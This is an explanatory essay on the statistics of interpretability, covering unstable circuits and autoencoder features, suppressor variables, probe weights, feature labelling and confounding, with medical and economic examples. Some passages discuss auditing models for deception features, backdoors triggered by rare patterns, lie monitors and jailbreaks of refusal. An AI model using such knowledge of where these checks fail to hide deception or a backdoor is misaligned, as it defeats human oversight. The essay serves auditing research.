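For language models, researchers can at least repeat a search for circuits and compare the results. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026) did this in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* with three small models and three standard tasks, such as completing a sentence with a year later than the one in the prompt. They created 100 new datasets by drawing examples at random from the original dataset, allowing repeats, and searched for a circuit with each one.

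The overlap between two circuits is the number of connections in both divided by the number in at least one, so identical circuits score 1 and circuits with nothing in common score 0. The average overlap was 0.56, which means that two circuits of the same size would share about 72% of their connections. Rewording the prompts or generating fresh examples changed the circuits less, with an average overlap of about 0.8.

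The search settings could matter far more. For the task about years, two versions of the search found circuits of 28 and 10 connections in a one-billion-parameter model. Each circuit disagreed with the full model on about a fifth of the inputs. As in Breiman's Rashomon effect, the two were almost equally faithful but shared only three connections.

Instability of this kind does not prove that several explanations are valid. Méloux and colleagues point out in their 2026 study that some of it may come from having too few examples or from the shortcuts that make the search feasible. When they calculated the effects of connections in GPT-2 exactly, a typical effect varied between inputs by about half its average size. With a common shortcut, the variation often exceeded the average. Many of the circuits were also poor explanations, and good ones might vary less. On one task, every circuit they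 found in the billion-parameter model disagreed with the full model on more than two thirds of the inputs.

### Features that depend on the seed and the size

Training a sparse autoencoder starts from random numbers set by a seed. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained autoencoders on the same model with the same data in the same order, changing only the seed. They paired each feature in one autoencoder with a feature in the other and counted it as shared if the two directions were similar enough. Two autoencoders with 131,000 features each, trained on part of the language model Llama 3 8B, shared only 30% of their features. For a smaller model, the figure was 42%. Even with nine autoencoders trained on the smaller model, about 35% of the features in any one of them appeared in none of the others.

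Some features that appeared in only one of a pair of autoencoders were easy to interpret. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, while its closest counterpart in the other autoencoder responded to characters inside longer words. These differences matter because some researchers hope to list all of a model's features and use the list to check, for example, that "a model will never lie". If training a second autoencoder produces a different list, an auditor who finds no deception feature in the first list can't conclude that the model has none.

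Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) give reasons to worry less in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They trained 96 autoencoders on GPT-2 and found that about 52% of features reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs, while about 10% reappeared in at most 5%. Removing stable features harmed the model's predictions much more than removing four times as many unstable ones. The researchers chose that ratio because unstable features are active less often.

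The unstable features rarely returned individually, but as a group they covered roughly the same part of the space of possible activity in each run. The lender's two bureaus are a similar case, since the data determine the sum of the coefficients but not how it is divided between them. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced the effect with artificial data in which 20 of the true features lay in a single plane. The autoencoders could recover the plane but not the individual features. The researchers caution that this may not explain every unstable feature in a real model.

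Features with low average importance can still matter for safety. The unstable features mostly responded to rare surface patterns, such as particular word fragments or capital letters. A backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a secret phrase triggers, could depend on such a pattern.

The features found also depend on the autoencoder's size. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, compared eight autoencoders for GPT-2, with between 768 and 98,304 features. They added features from larger autoencoders to smaller ones and checked whether the smaller ones then reconstructed the model's activity better. Some features improved the reconstruction, which means the smaller autoencoders had missed something. For example, the autoencoder with 1,536 features had one for the phrase "make sure", and the one with 768 had nothing similar.

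Other features repeated what the smaller autoencoder already had, sometimes in combination. If a model represents three colours and three shapes, a small autoencoder could use six features and describe a blue square with two of them. A larger one could use nine, one for each combination, and describe the blue square with just one. Training favours the second arrangement because it rewards having few features active at once. When Leask and colleagues trained another autoencoder on the features of a large one, the new one split a feature for Einstein into features for scientists, famous people and Germany, among others. These splits captured only 55% of the variation in the large autoencoder's feature directions, so many features may not divide so neatly. The researchers found no autoencoder size that gave a complete list of indivisible features, and recommend choosing the size to suit the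 task.

### Whether an explanation needs to be unique

One reply is that an explanation doesn't need to be unique if it lets people predict and control the model. Méloux and colleagues (2025) treat this as reasonable. They note that defenders of one interpretability method gave this reply when critics objected that the method might work through dormant pathways, which the network doesn't normally use. Similarly, the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions of classical mechanics describe the world in different terms but predict the same result for every experiment, so an engineer can safely use either.

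The reply succeeds when all the surviving explanations agree about the decision at hand. *Position* (McCormick, 2026), a paper about machine learning in science, defines a question as identified when every mechanism compatible with the evidence and assumptions gives the same answer. The coefficients in the two-bureau formula are not identified, but the prediction of 6 for a borrower with three late payments at both bureaus is. The prediction when only the first bureau reports a late payment is not identified.

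Extra knowledge can still narrow the range of possible coefficients. If the lender knows that a reported late payment never lowers risk, neither coefficient can be negative. Since they add up to 2, each must lie between 0 and 2. The predicted risk for an applicant with one late payment, reported only by the first bureau, must then also lie between 0 and 2. McCormick calls this partial identification. If the lender refuses only applicants with a predicted risk above 3, it can accept this applicant without knowing the exact value of either coefficient.

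Two explanations lead to different safety verdicts when the verdict depends on a case for which they make different predictions. Suppose an auditor tests whether a model refuses to help build bombs, and every test prompt contains the word "bomb". The model may recognise dangerous requests, or it may only react to the word. Both explanations fit every test, but they predict opposite results for a request that describes the device without naming it. McCormick gives a historical example. People who blamed disease on foul air and people who blamed germs both expected more illness in filthy neighbourhoods, and cleaning up helped whichever theory was right. But the two theories make different predictions about water that looks and smells clean but contains germs.

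Two explanations that predict the same output for every input can also lead to different repairs. If two circuits can each produce a harmful behaviour, an auditor who finds and disables one may wrongly believe the problem is solved. A circuit passes the usual test if it can produce the behaviour on its own, but disabling it removes the behaviour only if no other circuit can produce it. The 85 circuits in the XOR network show that this redundancy is possible, but circuits in such a small network must overlap heavily, so disabling a shared neuron might stop many of them at once.

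In both cases, the auditor can settle the matter by experiment, but first has to think of the rival explanation. Many safety decisions can therefore be made without a unique explanation, as long as someone looks for rivals that would change the verdict. That search is harder when a study reports only one circuit.

### What narrows the choice

McCormick argues that researchers can narrow the set of compatible mechanisms with assumptions about the mechanism or how the measurements arise from it, or with data from new conditions in which those mechanisms predict different results. More data of the same kind is not enough. McCormick proves this for a favourable case, in which each group of measurements depends on a single hidden factor and preserves all the information about it. Even then, many reversible recodings of the hidden factors fit the measurements equally well.

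*Characterizing Mechanistic Uniqueness and Identifiability Through Circuit Analysis* reports that in small networks trained on logic tasks, methods that encourage sparsity correlated only weakly with having a unique circuit. Wider layers and simpler tasks both produced significantly more equivalent circuits, which agrees with the XOR experiments. In those experiments, choosing the simplest or sparsest circuit also failed to single out one explanation. The weight-sparse transformers described earlier have much smaller circuits than ordinary models, but other circuits of the same size might still explain the same behavior.

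Features are easier to stabilise, though the methods usually have drawbacks. Gerasimov and colleagues found that in an older type of autoencoder, which penalises the total activity of its features, only 0.3% of features were unstable, compared with 9.8% in the type they mainly studied. But the older type explained only 83% of the variation in the model's activity, instead of 89%. Longer training also reduced instability, but the share of unstable features levelled off at about 8%. They also pooled features from many runs, kept those that recurred most often and trained briefly from there. This made the features much more stable with almost no loss of accuracy. Further training made some of them less stable again, which suggests that the discarded directions had carried useful information.

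For circuits, Méloux and colleagues (2026) recommend that researchers repeat their search on resampled data and report how much the results overlap. They tentatively suggest a minimum average overlap of 0.8. This test would expose many fragile circuits, but a high score wouldn't show that a circuit is the only valid one, because a search may return the same one of several valid circuits every time. Similarly, many regression programs drop the second of two identical inputs, so they would report coefficients of (2, 0) for the lender's two bureaus on every run.

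## Whether a parameter refers to what its name says

Data can single out one set of coefficients and still leave readers wrong about what each coefficient refers to. Suppose a clinic uses two sensors to measure a brain signal, s. The first picks up the signal mixed with the patient's heartbeat, d, and the second picks up only the heartbeat:

x₁ = s + d

x₂ = d

Subtracting the second reading from the first gives s exactly, so the best linear model has weights of 1 and −1. The weights are equal in size, but the second sensor carries no information about s. Statisticians call x₂ a suppressor variable, an input that has no association with the target but improves the prediction by cancelling noise in another input.

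Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, use this example to warn brain researchers against reading a classifier's weights as a map, since a surgeon who did so might cut the wrong tissue. A suppressor can even get the larger weight. In another of their examples, two classes differ by 3 units on the first sensor and not at all on the second, but the two sensors share some noise. The best classifier gives the second sensor twice the weight of the first. Adding the second sensor raises the correlation between the classifier's output and the true class from 0.83 to 0.92.

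A larger sample doesn't help, because the weights are already right for making predictions. Haufe and colleagues simulated 100 datasets from a grid of 64 sensors, so they knew where the signal was. The weights correlated only 0.44 to 0.76 with the signal's true pattern across the grid, depending on the fitting method. Every method, including one that drives many weights to zero, put large weights in a corner that contained no signal. These misleading weights recurred across datasets, so an analyst who only checked whether they were repeatable would have found nothing wrong.

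### Age as a correction to blood pressure

Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, give a medical example, which is easier to follow with some invented numbers. Suppose normal blood pressure is 100 plus half a person's age, and the risk of a disease depends only on how far someone is above normal. The best score is then:

score = blood pressure − 0.5 × age − 100

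With a reading of 140, a 40-year-old scores 20 and an 80-year-old scores 0. If people of all ages are equally likely to be above normal, the disease is equally common at every age, yet age has a coefficient of −0.5.

This coefficient is correct on the formula reading. It is also correct on the association reading, because older people have less disease than younger people with the same blood pressure. But it would be wrong to conclude that old age protects people, because the number beside "age" is a correction to the measured blood pressure.

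The mistake could lead an auditor to make the model worse. Suppose the auditor sees the coefficient, objects to age discrimination and tells the clinic to score people on blood pressure alone. The average score, which didn't change with age before, now rises by half a point with each year of age, although older people are no more likely to have the disease. Haufe and colleagues (2026) raise the same possibility for hiring. A weight on sex or race can't by itself show whether a model is exploiting that attribute or removing the attribute's influence from another input.

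Common tests of importance also don't show whether a parameter refers to what its name says. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues, 2023) works through a two-input case like the one with the sensors. Setting the suppressor's weight to zero or shuffling its values increased the error. Both tests therefore rate the suppressor as important, which is true of its role in the formula but doesn't mean that it is related to the target.

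Choosing an interpretable model, as Rudin recommends, does not prevent this problem. Haufe and colleagues (2026) point out that several popular methods for explaining opaque models return the weights when the model is linear, so people can misread the readable model in the same way as the separate explanation. They grant that a model with few inputs gives people fewer to investigate.

### Converting weights into patterns

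Haufe and colleagues (2013) propose keeping the weights for prediction and calculating a second set of numbers, called a pattern, for interpretation. For a model with one output, ŝ, the pattern's entry for input xᵢ is:

aᵢ = Cov(xᵢ, ŝ) / Var(ŝ)

Cov is the covariance, which measures how much two quantities vary together, and Var is the variance. The entry is the average rise in xᵢ when the output rises by one. In the example with the two sensors, the output equals s. If the heartbeat is unrelated to the brain signal, the first reading rises by one whenever s does, and the second doesn't change on average. The weights (1, −1) become the pattern (1, 0), which correctly places the signal at the first sensor only. In the simulations, the patterns correlated with the true one at 0.96 to 0.99. The conversion matters most when inputs are strongly related, because when they are uncorrelated, an input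 with no association with the output already has a weight of zero.

Even with the pattern, anyone who wants to bound the effect of input errors still needs the weights. If the second sensor reads one unit too high, the model's output falls by one. This can be predicted from the sensor's weight of −1, but not from its pattern value of zero.

Patterns can mislead too. If the model extracts the signal poorly, noise left in its output shows up in the pattern. If two brain processes tend to occur together, the pattern for one also highlights sensors that pick up the other. For a model fitted by ordinary least squares, the pattern is proportional to the covariance between each input and the target, which the analyst could calculate without fitting a model. The pattern is therefore better evidence about where the data contain information than about how the model works.

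The formula also assumes a linear model. Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen extend the idea in *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) by fitting a linear approximation of the model around one input and converting its weights into a pattern. On test images where they knew which pixels mattered, this method assigned less importance to irrelevant pixels than existing methods did, but it needs enough representative data near the input. They also note that earlier extensions to deep networks performed poorly on non-linear problems with suppressors.

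### Variables that are too vague

The conversion assumes that the input's name has a clear meaning. A regression of mortality on body mass index (BMI), a measure of weight relative to height, gives a coefficient for BMI without specifying how BMI would change. Exercise, surgery and illness can all lower BMI, but they may have very different effects on how long people live.

In *Does Water Kill?* (2016), the epidemiologist Miguel Hernán argues that "what is the effect of obesity on mortality?" is not a good scientific question. In an earlier version of the argument, quoted in *Causality and causal inference in epidemiology*, Hernán and Taubman wrote that nobody knows how each person in an observational study came to have a BMI of 20, so the outcome if someone were "assigned" that BMI is "too vague a concept". On this view, it makes no sense to say that obesity causes 100,000 deaths a year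 without naming an intervention that would prevent them. *What Does the Population Attributable Fraction Mean?* (Levine, 2006) adds that better data and statistical models can't fix this.

Critics think this requirement is too strict. *Causality and causal inference in epidemiology* objects that it would also rule out high blood pressure, high cholesterol and inherited cancer genes as causes, even though epidemiologists have studied such states successfully. *Does Obesity Shorten Life?* argues that a variable can be a cause because other variables respond to it, even if no one can manipulate it directly.

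*Causal models and causal modelling in obesity* recounts a proposal by Yanovski and colleagues that could narrow the disagreement. They suggested randomly assigning people to several treatments that reduce weight by different mechanisms. If all the treatments improve health by similar amounts, weight loss itself is probably responsible. If they don't, a single coefficient for weight averages over effects that a doctor needs to distinguish. The lender's debt ratio has the same problem, because a borrower can lower it by repaying debt or by getting a higher credit limit.

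Readers can discover such problems only by learning where the numbers came from. The statistician David Freedman returned to this point often, and his 1991 essay on "shoe leather" research argued that statistical technique rarely makes up for poor knowledge of the subject. *Statistical Models and Causal Inference* (Freedman, 2009), which includes the essay, contrasts typical regression studies with John Snow's work on cholera in Victorian London. Snow worked hard to gather his own data and established that circumstances had divided people into groups almost as an experiment would have. Freedman warned that regression equations usually rest on "many somewhat arbitrary choices", though they may look precise.

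### What the weights of a probe show

The problem with suppressors also applies to neural networks, because a linear probe is a regression on the network's activations. A probe for false statements may put a large weight on a neuron that is equally active for true and false statements. That neuron might track sentence length, and the probe might use it to subtract the effect of length from the activation of a second neuron, which responds to both length and falsehood.

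One remedy is to use the difference-in-means direction, which is the network's average activity on false statements minus its average activity on true ones. In the example with two classes and two sensors, this direction is (3, 0), while the best classifier's weights are in the ratio 1 to 2. The difference in means points the same way as the pattern. This is always true for a probe fitted by least squares, but not exactly true for logistic regression, the usual choice for probes.

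The weights are better for a monitor that only has to detect false statements, because they cancel more of the noise. The difference in means is better for finding which neurons respond to falsehood, but it also includes every other difference between the true and false statements. If the false statements in the dataset happen to be longer, part of the direction represents length.

Neither direction shows that the network uses the information. A network that processes a film review takes in a great deal of information that may never affect its output. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), a position paper on the statistics of interpretability, cites work by Ravichander and colleagues in which probes recovered information that a network had merely inherited from its inputs. A probe that detects deception with high accuracy is therefore evidence that the activations distinguish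 deceptive text from honest text, but not that the network relies on that distinction when it generates text.

### How features get their labels

Researchers usually label a feature by collecting the passages that activate it most strongly and asking a person or a language model what the passages have in common. They can score the label by having another model use it to predict where the feature will be active in new text. The score measures how well the predictions match the feature's real activity.

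The passages that most strongly activate a feature can give a false impression of what it represents. Suppose the top 20 are all about Texas, so researchers label the feature "Texas". The label would be too narrow if the feature also responds more weakly to every other state, and too broad if it responds only to the minority of Texas mentions that are about oil. Researchers would find the first error only by looking at weaker activations, and the second only by looking at passages about Texas that leave the feature inactive. A score based mainly on the strongest examples would not reveal either error.

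In 2021, Bolukbasi and colleagues found a more serious problem while studying BERT, an early language model from Google. From each of several datasets, they gathered the sentences that most strongly activated individual neurons. A neuron's top sentences would suggest one clear concept in one dataset and a different concept in another. Either concept looked like a convincing label to someone who had seen only one dataset. Any collection of text covers a small part of what people can write, so its top examples show only what the neuron responds to most within that part.

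A good label may not reflect anything the network learned. Heap and colleagues reported in 2025 that sparse autoencoders found apparently interpretable features in untrained transformers with random weights. One likely reason is that text itself has a lot of structure. A random network still responds differently to different words, so an autoencoder may find a feature that is active whenever a particular word appears. The label for that feature would be accurate, but it would describe the text rather than a skill of the network.

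### The dead salmon test

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes its title from a 2009 demonstration in which Bennett and colleagues put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found regions of the salmon's brain that appeared to respond. They had tested many regions without correcting for the number of tests. With the usual 5% threshold, about 50 out of every 1,000 unrelated measurements will appear significant by chance.

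The paper reproduces the effect with a randomised BERT. Several measures of its activity correlated with whether a film review was positive or negative, though the usual correction would probably remove these results. Correcting for the number of tests is less help when a method finds something real that has nothing to do with training, such as the structure of the text. For those cases, the paper recommends running the same analysis on many copies of the network with random weights. If there are B random copies, and k of them score at least as well as the trained network, the p-value is:

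p = (1 + k) / (B + 1)

A small p-value means that random networks rarely do as well. The lowest possible value is about 0.01 with 100 copies and just under 0.05 with only 20.

The paper tries this on three probes, one of which reads the sentiment of film reviews from BERT. That probe did much better than random guessing on every layer of the trained model, but its accuracy on each layer was statistically indistinguishable from its accuracy on the same layer in 100 random copies. Its accuracy was therefore poor evidence of learning, since a probe on a random network can pick up on words such as "dreadful" and "superb". BERT may still have learned something about sentiment, and the trained model's advantage over the random copies did tend to grow in later layers.

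The second probe identifies parts of speech. Only BERT's middle layers did significantly better than random copies, and their margin over those copies was much smaller than their margin over guessing.

The third probe predicts the latitude and longitude of places from their names, using a language model with 160 million parameters. Here the random copies kept the trained model's embeddings, the numbers that represent each word before the first layer. The embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variation in location, and passing them through random layers reduced this to about 38%. The trained model's final layers did clearly better than the random ones. So the trained layers had learned some geography, though much of the information the probe used was already in the embeddings.

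The paper distinguishes four ways in which an explanation can fail, and random networks help with only some of them.

| Failure | Example | Whether random networks expose it |
|---|---|---|
| Estimation error | A neuron seems to track sentiment in one small sample | Partly, but larger samples and corrections for multiple tests are the main remedy |
| Misspecification | Researchers look for a single direction, but the network represents the concept in another way | Not directly, so researchers should report how badly their best explanation fits |
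| Non-identifiability | Two incompatible circuits explain the behaviour equally well | No |
| Mismatch between measurement and claim | A probe can read a concept, and researchers claim that the network computes it | Often |

The paper calls the test a low bar and non-identifiability the deeper problem. Some mismatches also pass the test. A trained network may compute a concept far better than a random network does but never use it. A probe may outperform every random copy while giving a large weight to a suppressor. A BERT neuron whose label fits only one dataset could pass if researchers test it only on that dataset. The test is still worth running because it takes little work and a failure is informative. If random networks produce equally good "deception" features, an auditor shouldn't rely on the trained network's.

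### Checking a label

Defenders of feature labels can rightly reply that a label is a hypothesis, which researchers can test in two ways. They can check whether it predicts the feature's activity in text that wasn't used to write the label. They can also strengthen or remove the feature and see whether the output changes as the label implies. This second test gives networks an advantage over Hernán's example, because setting an activation to zero is one exact operation, while there are many ways to lower a person's BMI.

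A label needs to pass both tests, because each catches errors that the other misses. Suppose the two sensors are components of a network, and a researcher labels the second one "evidence against s" because its weight is −1. Raising its activity by one lowers the output by one, so the intervention seems to confirm the label. But new data would refute it, because the component is just as active when s is high as when s is low. If the network instead carries information that it doesn't use, the label correctly predicts activity in new text, but changing that activity has no effect on the output.

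The new text should also come from different sources than the dataset that produced the label. Testing the label on held-out sentences from that dataset may only repeat the mistake that Bolukbasi and colleagues found with BERT.

A feature's label can still be vague even when the intervention on the feature is exact. A feature labelled "deception" might respond to lies the model tells, to stories about liars or to requests for help with a surprise party. An auditor who wants to monitor lying needs to know which. Researchers could adapt the idea of Yanovski and colleagues by producing deception in several unrelated ways, such as false claims about the model's own actions, misleading statements that are literally true and bluffs in a game. If the feature responds to only one of these, the label "deception" is wrong.

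## Whether a parameter reflects a cause

A coefficient can be unique and correctly named and still mislead anyone who uses it to decide what to change. Suppose a lender gives each customer a risk index and wants to know whether extra credit cards make people riskier. Among customers with the same income, each extra card raises the index by 0.3, because it makes overspending easier. Each extra $20,000 of income lowers the index by 1. Banks offer more cards to people with high incomes, so customers with one more card earn $14,000 more on average, which lowers their index by 0.7.

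The lender never recorded income. When it compares customers by number of cards alone, each extra card adds 0.3 points of risk, but the higher income that tends to go with it subtracts 0.7. The coefficient of cards is therefore −0.4, and the lender might try to reduce its losses by offering everyone another card.

### Leaving a variable out

Economists call this omitted-variable bias. Let y be the outcome, x the recorded input and z the omitted one. The full regression is

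y = α + βx + γz + e

where α is a constant and e is the part of y that the two inputs leave unexplained. The omitted variable can itself be regressed on x:

z = c + δx + u

Putting the second equation into the first gives

y = (α + γc) + (β + γδ)x + (γu + e)

Least squares makes both e and u uncorrelated with x, so a regression of y on x alone has the coefficient β + γδ. For the lender, β = 0.3, γ = −1 and δ = 0.7, which gives 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4. With one omitted variable, the bias disappears only if that variable does not affect the outcome (γ = 0) or is uncorrelated with the recorded input (δ = 0). For logistic regression, the formula is only a rough guide, because omitting a variable can change the other coefficients even when δ is zero.

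The −0.4 is correct as a measure of association, and it gives the best linear prediction for a lender who knows only how many cards someone has. An analyst who suspects that omitting income has biased the coefficient can work out the direction of the bias from the formula. Income lowers risk and rises with the number of cards, so γδ is negative and the true coefficient must be above −0.4. But this requires knowledge about income that the regression doesn't contain. The biases from two omitted variables may also cancel out, with one contributing −0.7 and the other +0.7, in which case adding only one of them to the regression can move the coefficient further from its true value.

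An analyst who has recorded the third variable still has to decide whether to adjust for it. *Simpson's Paradox, Lord's Paradox, and Suppression Effects are the same phenomenon* gives the example of birth weight and blood pressure. Among adults of similar weight, those who were small babies have higher blood pressure. In the whole group the relation reverses, because small babies tend to become smaller adults, who have lower blood pressure. Both results are calculated correctly, and the analyst should choose which to report based on the research question.

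### Adding the wrong variable

Including every available variable isn't a safe remedy either. Babies whose mothers smoke are more likely to have a low birth weight and to die in infancy. Yet among babies with a low birth weight, those whose mothers smoke die less often. In 2006 Hernández-Díaz, Schisterman and Hernán proposed an explanation of how this "birth-weight paradox" could arise even if smoking protects no babies.

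As an invented example, suppose 2% of babies have a serious birth defect that always causes low birth weight. The defect kills 20% of affected babies if the mother doesn't smoke and 22% if she does. Among babies without the defect, 0.5% die if the mother doesn't smoke and 1% if she does. Of 10,000 babies whose mothers smoke, 9,800 don't have the defect, and smoking causes low birth weight in 1,000 of these.

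| | Mothers who don't smoke | Mothers who smoke |
|---|---|---|
| Births | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Deaths | 89 | 142 |
| Babies with low birth weight | 200 | 1,200 |
| Deaths among those babies | 40 (20%) | 54 (4.5%) |

Smoking raises the risk for every baby in this example, but an analyst who looks only at small babies would conclude that it cuts mortality by more than three quarters. This happens because all the non-smokers' small babies have a birth defect, while most of the smokers' small babies are small only because of the smoking. *The formal approach to quantitative causal inference in epidemiology* quotes the epidemiologist Tyler VanderWeele making the same point about real births: if the mother doesn't smoke, something else must have made the baby small, and it may be much worse.

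Statisticians call this selection bias through a common effect. Smoking and birth defects are unrelated in the whole population, but both cause low birth weight, so they become related once an analyst holds birth weight fixed. Adjusting for another variable, the usual remedy for confounding, creates the error here. *Towards a unified perinatal theory* instead attributes a similar reversal, among babies born early, to how quickly the birth rate rises during pregnancy in high-risk groups. That reversal vanishes when researchers count deaths per fetus still at risk instead of per birth. Neither explanation gives reason to think that smoking helps small babies.

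The lender has the same problem whenever it fits a model to its past loans, because it knows only whether the applicants it accepted repaid. If it accepts applicants with a high income or a clean record, every low-income borrower it accepts has a clean record. Low income will then look safer than it is.

### Hormone therapy and heart disease

Hormone therapy is a real example from medicine. Doctors prescribe it, as oestrogen alone or with a second hormone called a progestin, to relieve the symptoms of menopause. In the 1980s and 1990s, several studies of women who had chosen whether to take it reported that it also protected the heart. Suissa (2012), in *Randomized Trials Built on Sand*, cites a 1998 summary of these studies that put the relative risk of coronary heart disease at 0.70 for users of oestrogen alone and 0.66 for users of the combination. A relative risk of 0.70 corresponds to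 a coefficient of about −0.36 in a regression on the log scale, and its sign is easy to read. American prescriptions rose from 13.6 million in 1982 to 31.7 million in 1992, partly because of these apparent benefits.

The Women's Health Initiative tested the claim by randomly assigning 16,608 women aged 50 to 79 to take the combined hormones or a placebo. The trial was due to last 8.5 years, but its organisers stopped it after an average of 5.2, when breast cancers crossed a limit set in advance and the overall risks exceeded the benefits. *Risks and Benefits of Estrogen Plus Progestin in Healthy Postmenopausal Women* (Writing Group for the Women's Health Initiative Investigators, 2002) reported a hazard ratio for coronary heart disease of 1.29, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.02 to 1.63. (A hazard ratio compares the rates at which two groups suffer an event.) This amounted to seven extra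 coronary events per 10,000 women per year. The hormones also reduced hip fractures and bowel cancer, and made no difference to overall mortality. The coronary interval only just excludes 1 and is not adjusted for the trial's several outcomes and repeated checks, so the evidence against a 30% reduction is much stronger than the evidence of harm.

Confounding was the obvious explanation, since women who chose hormones tended to be healthier and better off. The Women's Health Initiative could test this because it also followed women who had decided for themselves whether to take hormones. Prentice reports in *Data Analysis Methods and the Reliability of Analytic Epidemiologic Research* that, after adjustment for confounders, the hazard ratio for heart disease among these women was still considerably lower than in the trial. The two ratios agreed closely only when the investigators also accounted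 for how long each woman had been taking hormones.

Time mattered because the risk was not constant. In the trial's final data, the hazard ratio was 1.81 in the first year and 1.24 overall. If hormones raised the risk by 80% in the first year and lowered it by 10% after that, a study that enrolled women who had already taken them for several years would find a 10% reduction, however well it adjusted for wealth and health. Vandenbroucke and Pearce (2015), in *Point*, explain that most of the observational studies began with current users, who were mostly past the dangerous period. Reading the coefficient more carefully could not have exposed the mistake, because the formula did not include the date when each woman started taking hormones.

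Hernán, Alonso and colleagues (2008), in *Observational studies analyzed like randomized experiments*, corrected this error in the Nurses' Health Study, one of the main sources of the original claim. That study had sent women a questionnaire every two years. Earlier analyses counted a woman who started hormones between questionnaires as a non-user until the next one, and never counted her as a user if she had stopped by then. Hernán and colleagues instead treated each two-year period as the start of a new trial. They compared women who had just started hormones with eligible women who had not, and kept both groups as they were even if some women later started or stopped. The hazard ratio was 1.42 for the first two years (0.92 to 2.20) and 0.96 for the whole period (0.78 to 1.18). Both intervals include 1, but the large protective effect had disappeared even though the data came from the same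 study.

Suissa found another timing error, immortal time bias, in several of the studies. One study followed women after heart bypass surgery and reported that hormone users were 62% less likely to die. Of its 92 users, 50 had started hormones later, but the researchers counted them as users from the date of surgery. A woman who had surgery in 1972 and started hormones in 1982 contributed ten years of "hormone use" in which she could not have died, since she had to be alive in 1982 to start.

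Separating confounding from the start of follow-up matters because better data on income and health would help only with confounding. Confounding may still have played some part. Prentice notes that allowing for time since starting treatment didn't fully explain why the observational study showed a lower risk of stroke than the trial. He attributes the rest of the difference to some remaining bias. Vandenbroucke and Pearce point out that the same studies of current users were roughly right about blood clots, breast cancer and bowel cancer, where the effect did not change direction over time.

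### Whether timing changes the effect

The average participant in the Women's Health Initiative trial was 63, while most women who take hormones start around menopause. According to the timing hypothesis, hormones may be neutral or good for the heart if women start soon after menopause, and harmful if they start much later. Hernán and colleagues estimated hazard ratios of 0.84 for women within ten years of menopause and 1.12 for the rest, though the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.08). Prentice replied that the trial did not show this pattern.

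*Menopausal Hormone Therapy and Cardiovascular Risk* (Buzduga, Bobu and colleagues, 2026) reviews the later evidence. In a Danish trial, women who started hormones early had about half the combined rate of death, heart attack and heart failure of the comparison group, but the trial was small and participants knew their treatment. Another trial found that oestrogen slowed the thickening of neck arteries only in women who started early, which does not show that it prevents heart attacks. By contrast, a Swedish study of 919,614 women aged 50 to 58 linked combined hormone pills to a 21% higher risk of coronary disease (0% to 46%), while patches looked safer. In November 2026, Swain's *Contemporary hormone therapy does not worsen cardiovascular risk* reported a long-term study in which hormones did not raise the risk of heart attack, stroke, blood clots or death at ages 45 to 59.

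The FDA, the American drug regulator, moved in the same direction in February 2026, when it approved new labels for six hormone products that removed statements about cardiovascular disease from the "boxed warning", its most prominent kind. It did the same for three patches in October, although EconoTimes' *FDA Revises Warning Labels for Three More Menopause Patches* (2026) notes that the cardiovascular warnings remain elsewhere in the label. These changes do not restore the original claim that hormones prevent heart disease, and Buzduga and colleagues report that medical societies still do not recommend them for that purpose.

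### A regression tested against an experiment

Economists have a similar test case. In the 1970s an American programme, National Supported Work, randomly assigned disadvantaged workers to job training or to a control group. The men who received training later earned about $900 a year more than the controls. In 1986 the economist Robert LaLonde set the control group aside and drew comparison groups from national surveys, as a researcher without an experiment would have to. Compared with one survey group, the trained men earned about $15,600 less. Adjusting for age, schooling and race cut the gap to about $8,000, but the coefficient still implied that training had greatly reduced their earnings. Other comparison groups and formulas came closer to the experimental result, but an analyst without the experiment would not have known which to trust.

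Imbens and Xu reassessed the data in *LaLonde (1986) after Nearly Four Decades* (2024). When they limited the comparison to people who resembled the trainees, modern methods largely agreed with each other. But this agreement didn't show that the estimates were causal. When they used earnings from before the programme as the outcome, which training could not have changed, the methods still found differences. They make a fair case that observational methods have improved, mainly because economists now know to look for comparable people and run such checks. Both improvements come from studying the data rather than from examining the coefficients more closely.

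### Experiments inside a network

Researchers can record every activation in a neural network and rerun the network with any one of them changed, so they don't have to rely on comparison groups.

Suppose a network's output includes 0.3a − b, where a and b are two neurons in the same layer. An earlier neuron drives both, so b is on average 0.7 higher on prompts where a is one unit higher. A researcher who only observes the network will find that the output falls by an average of 0.4 for each unit of a, and treating that as the effect of a would repeat the lender's mistake. But if the researcher adds 1 to a and leaves b alone, the output rises by 0.3, which is the actual effect of a. The experiment works even if nobody knows that the earlier neuron exists. It also takes less than a second, whereas the Women's Health Initiative needed 16,608 women and five years.

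A hidden common cause inside the network is therefore a much smaller threat than one in a regression on observational data, and the long record of confounded coefficients in economics and medicine doesn't apply directly. The choice of prompts can still introduce confounding, as with the false statements that happened to be longer than the true ones.

### Three kinds of causal question

Even a well-run experiment supports only the kind of claim it tests. *Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) sorts claims about networks using computer scientist Judea Pearl's "causal ladder". The bottom rung is association, the middle is intervention, and the top is counterfactuals, meaning what would have happened in a particular case. The paper's example is a model that refuses harmful requests. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets around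 the refusal.

| Question | What an answer supports | What it does not support |
|---|---|---|
| Do certain activations go with refusal? | Researchers can predict refusal from this layer | This layer computes refusal |
| Does changing the activations cause refusal? | Changing this layer affects refusal under the tested conditions | This is the refusal mechanism, or the change will work on new jailbreaks |
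| For one successful jailbreak, what change would have caused refusal? | This change would have caused refusal on this run | The same change will work on other prompts |

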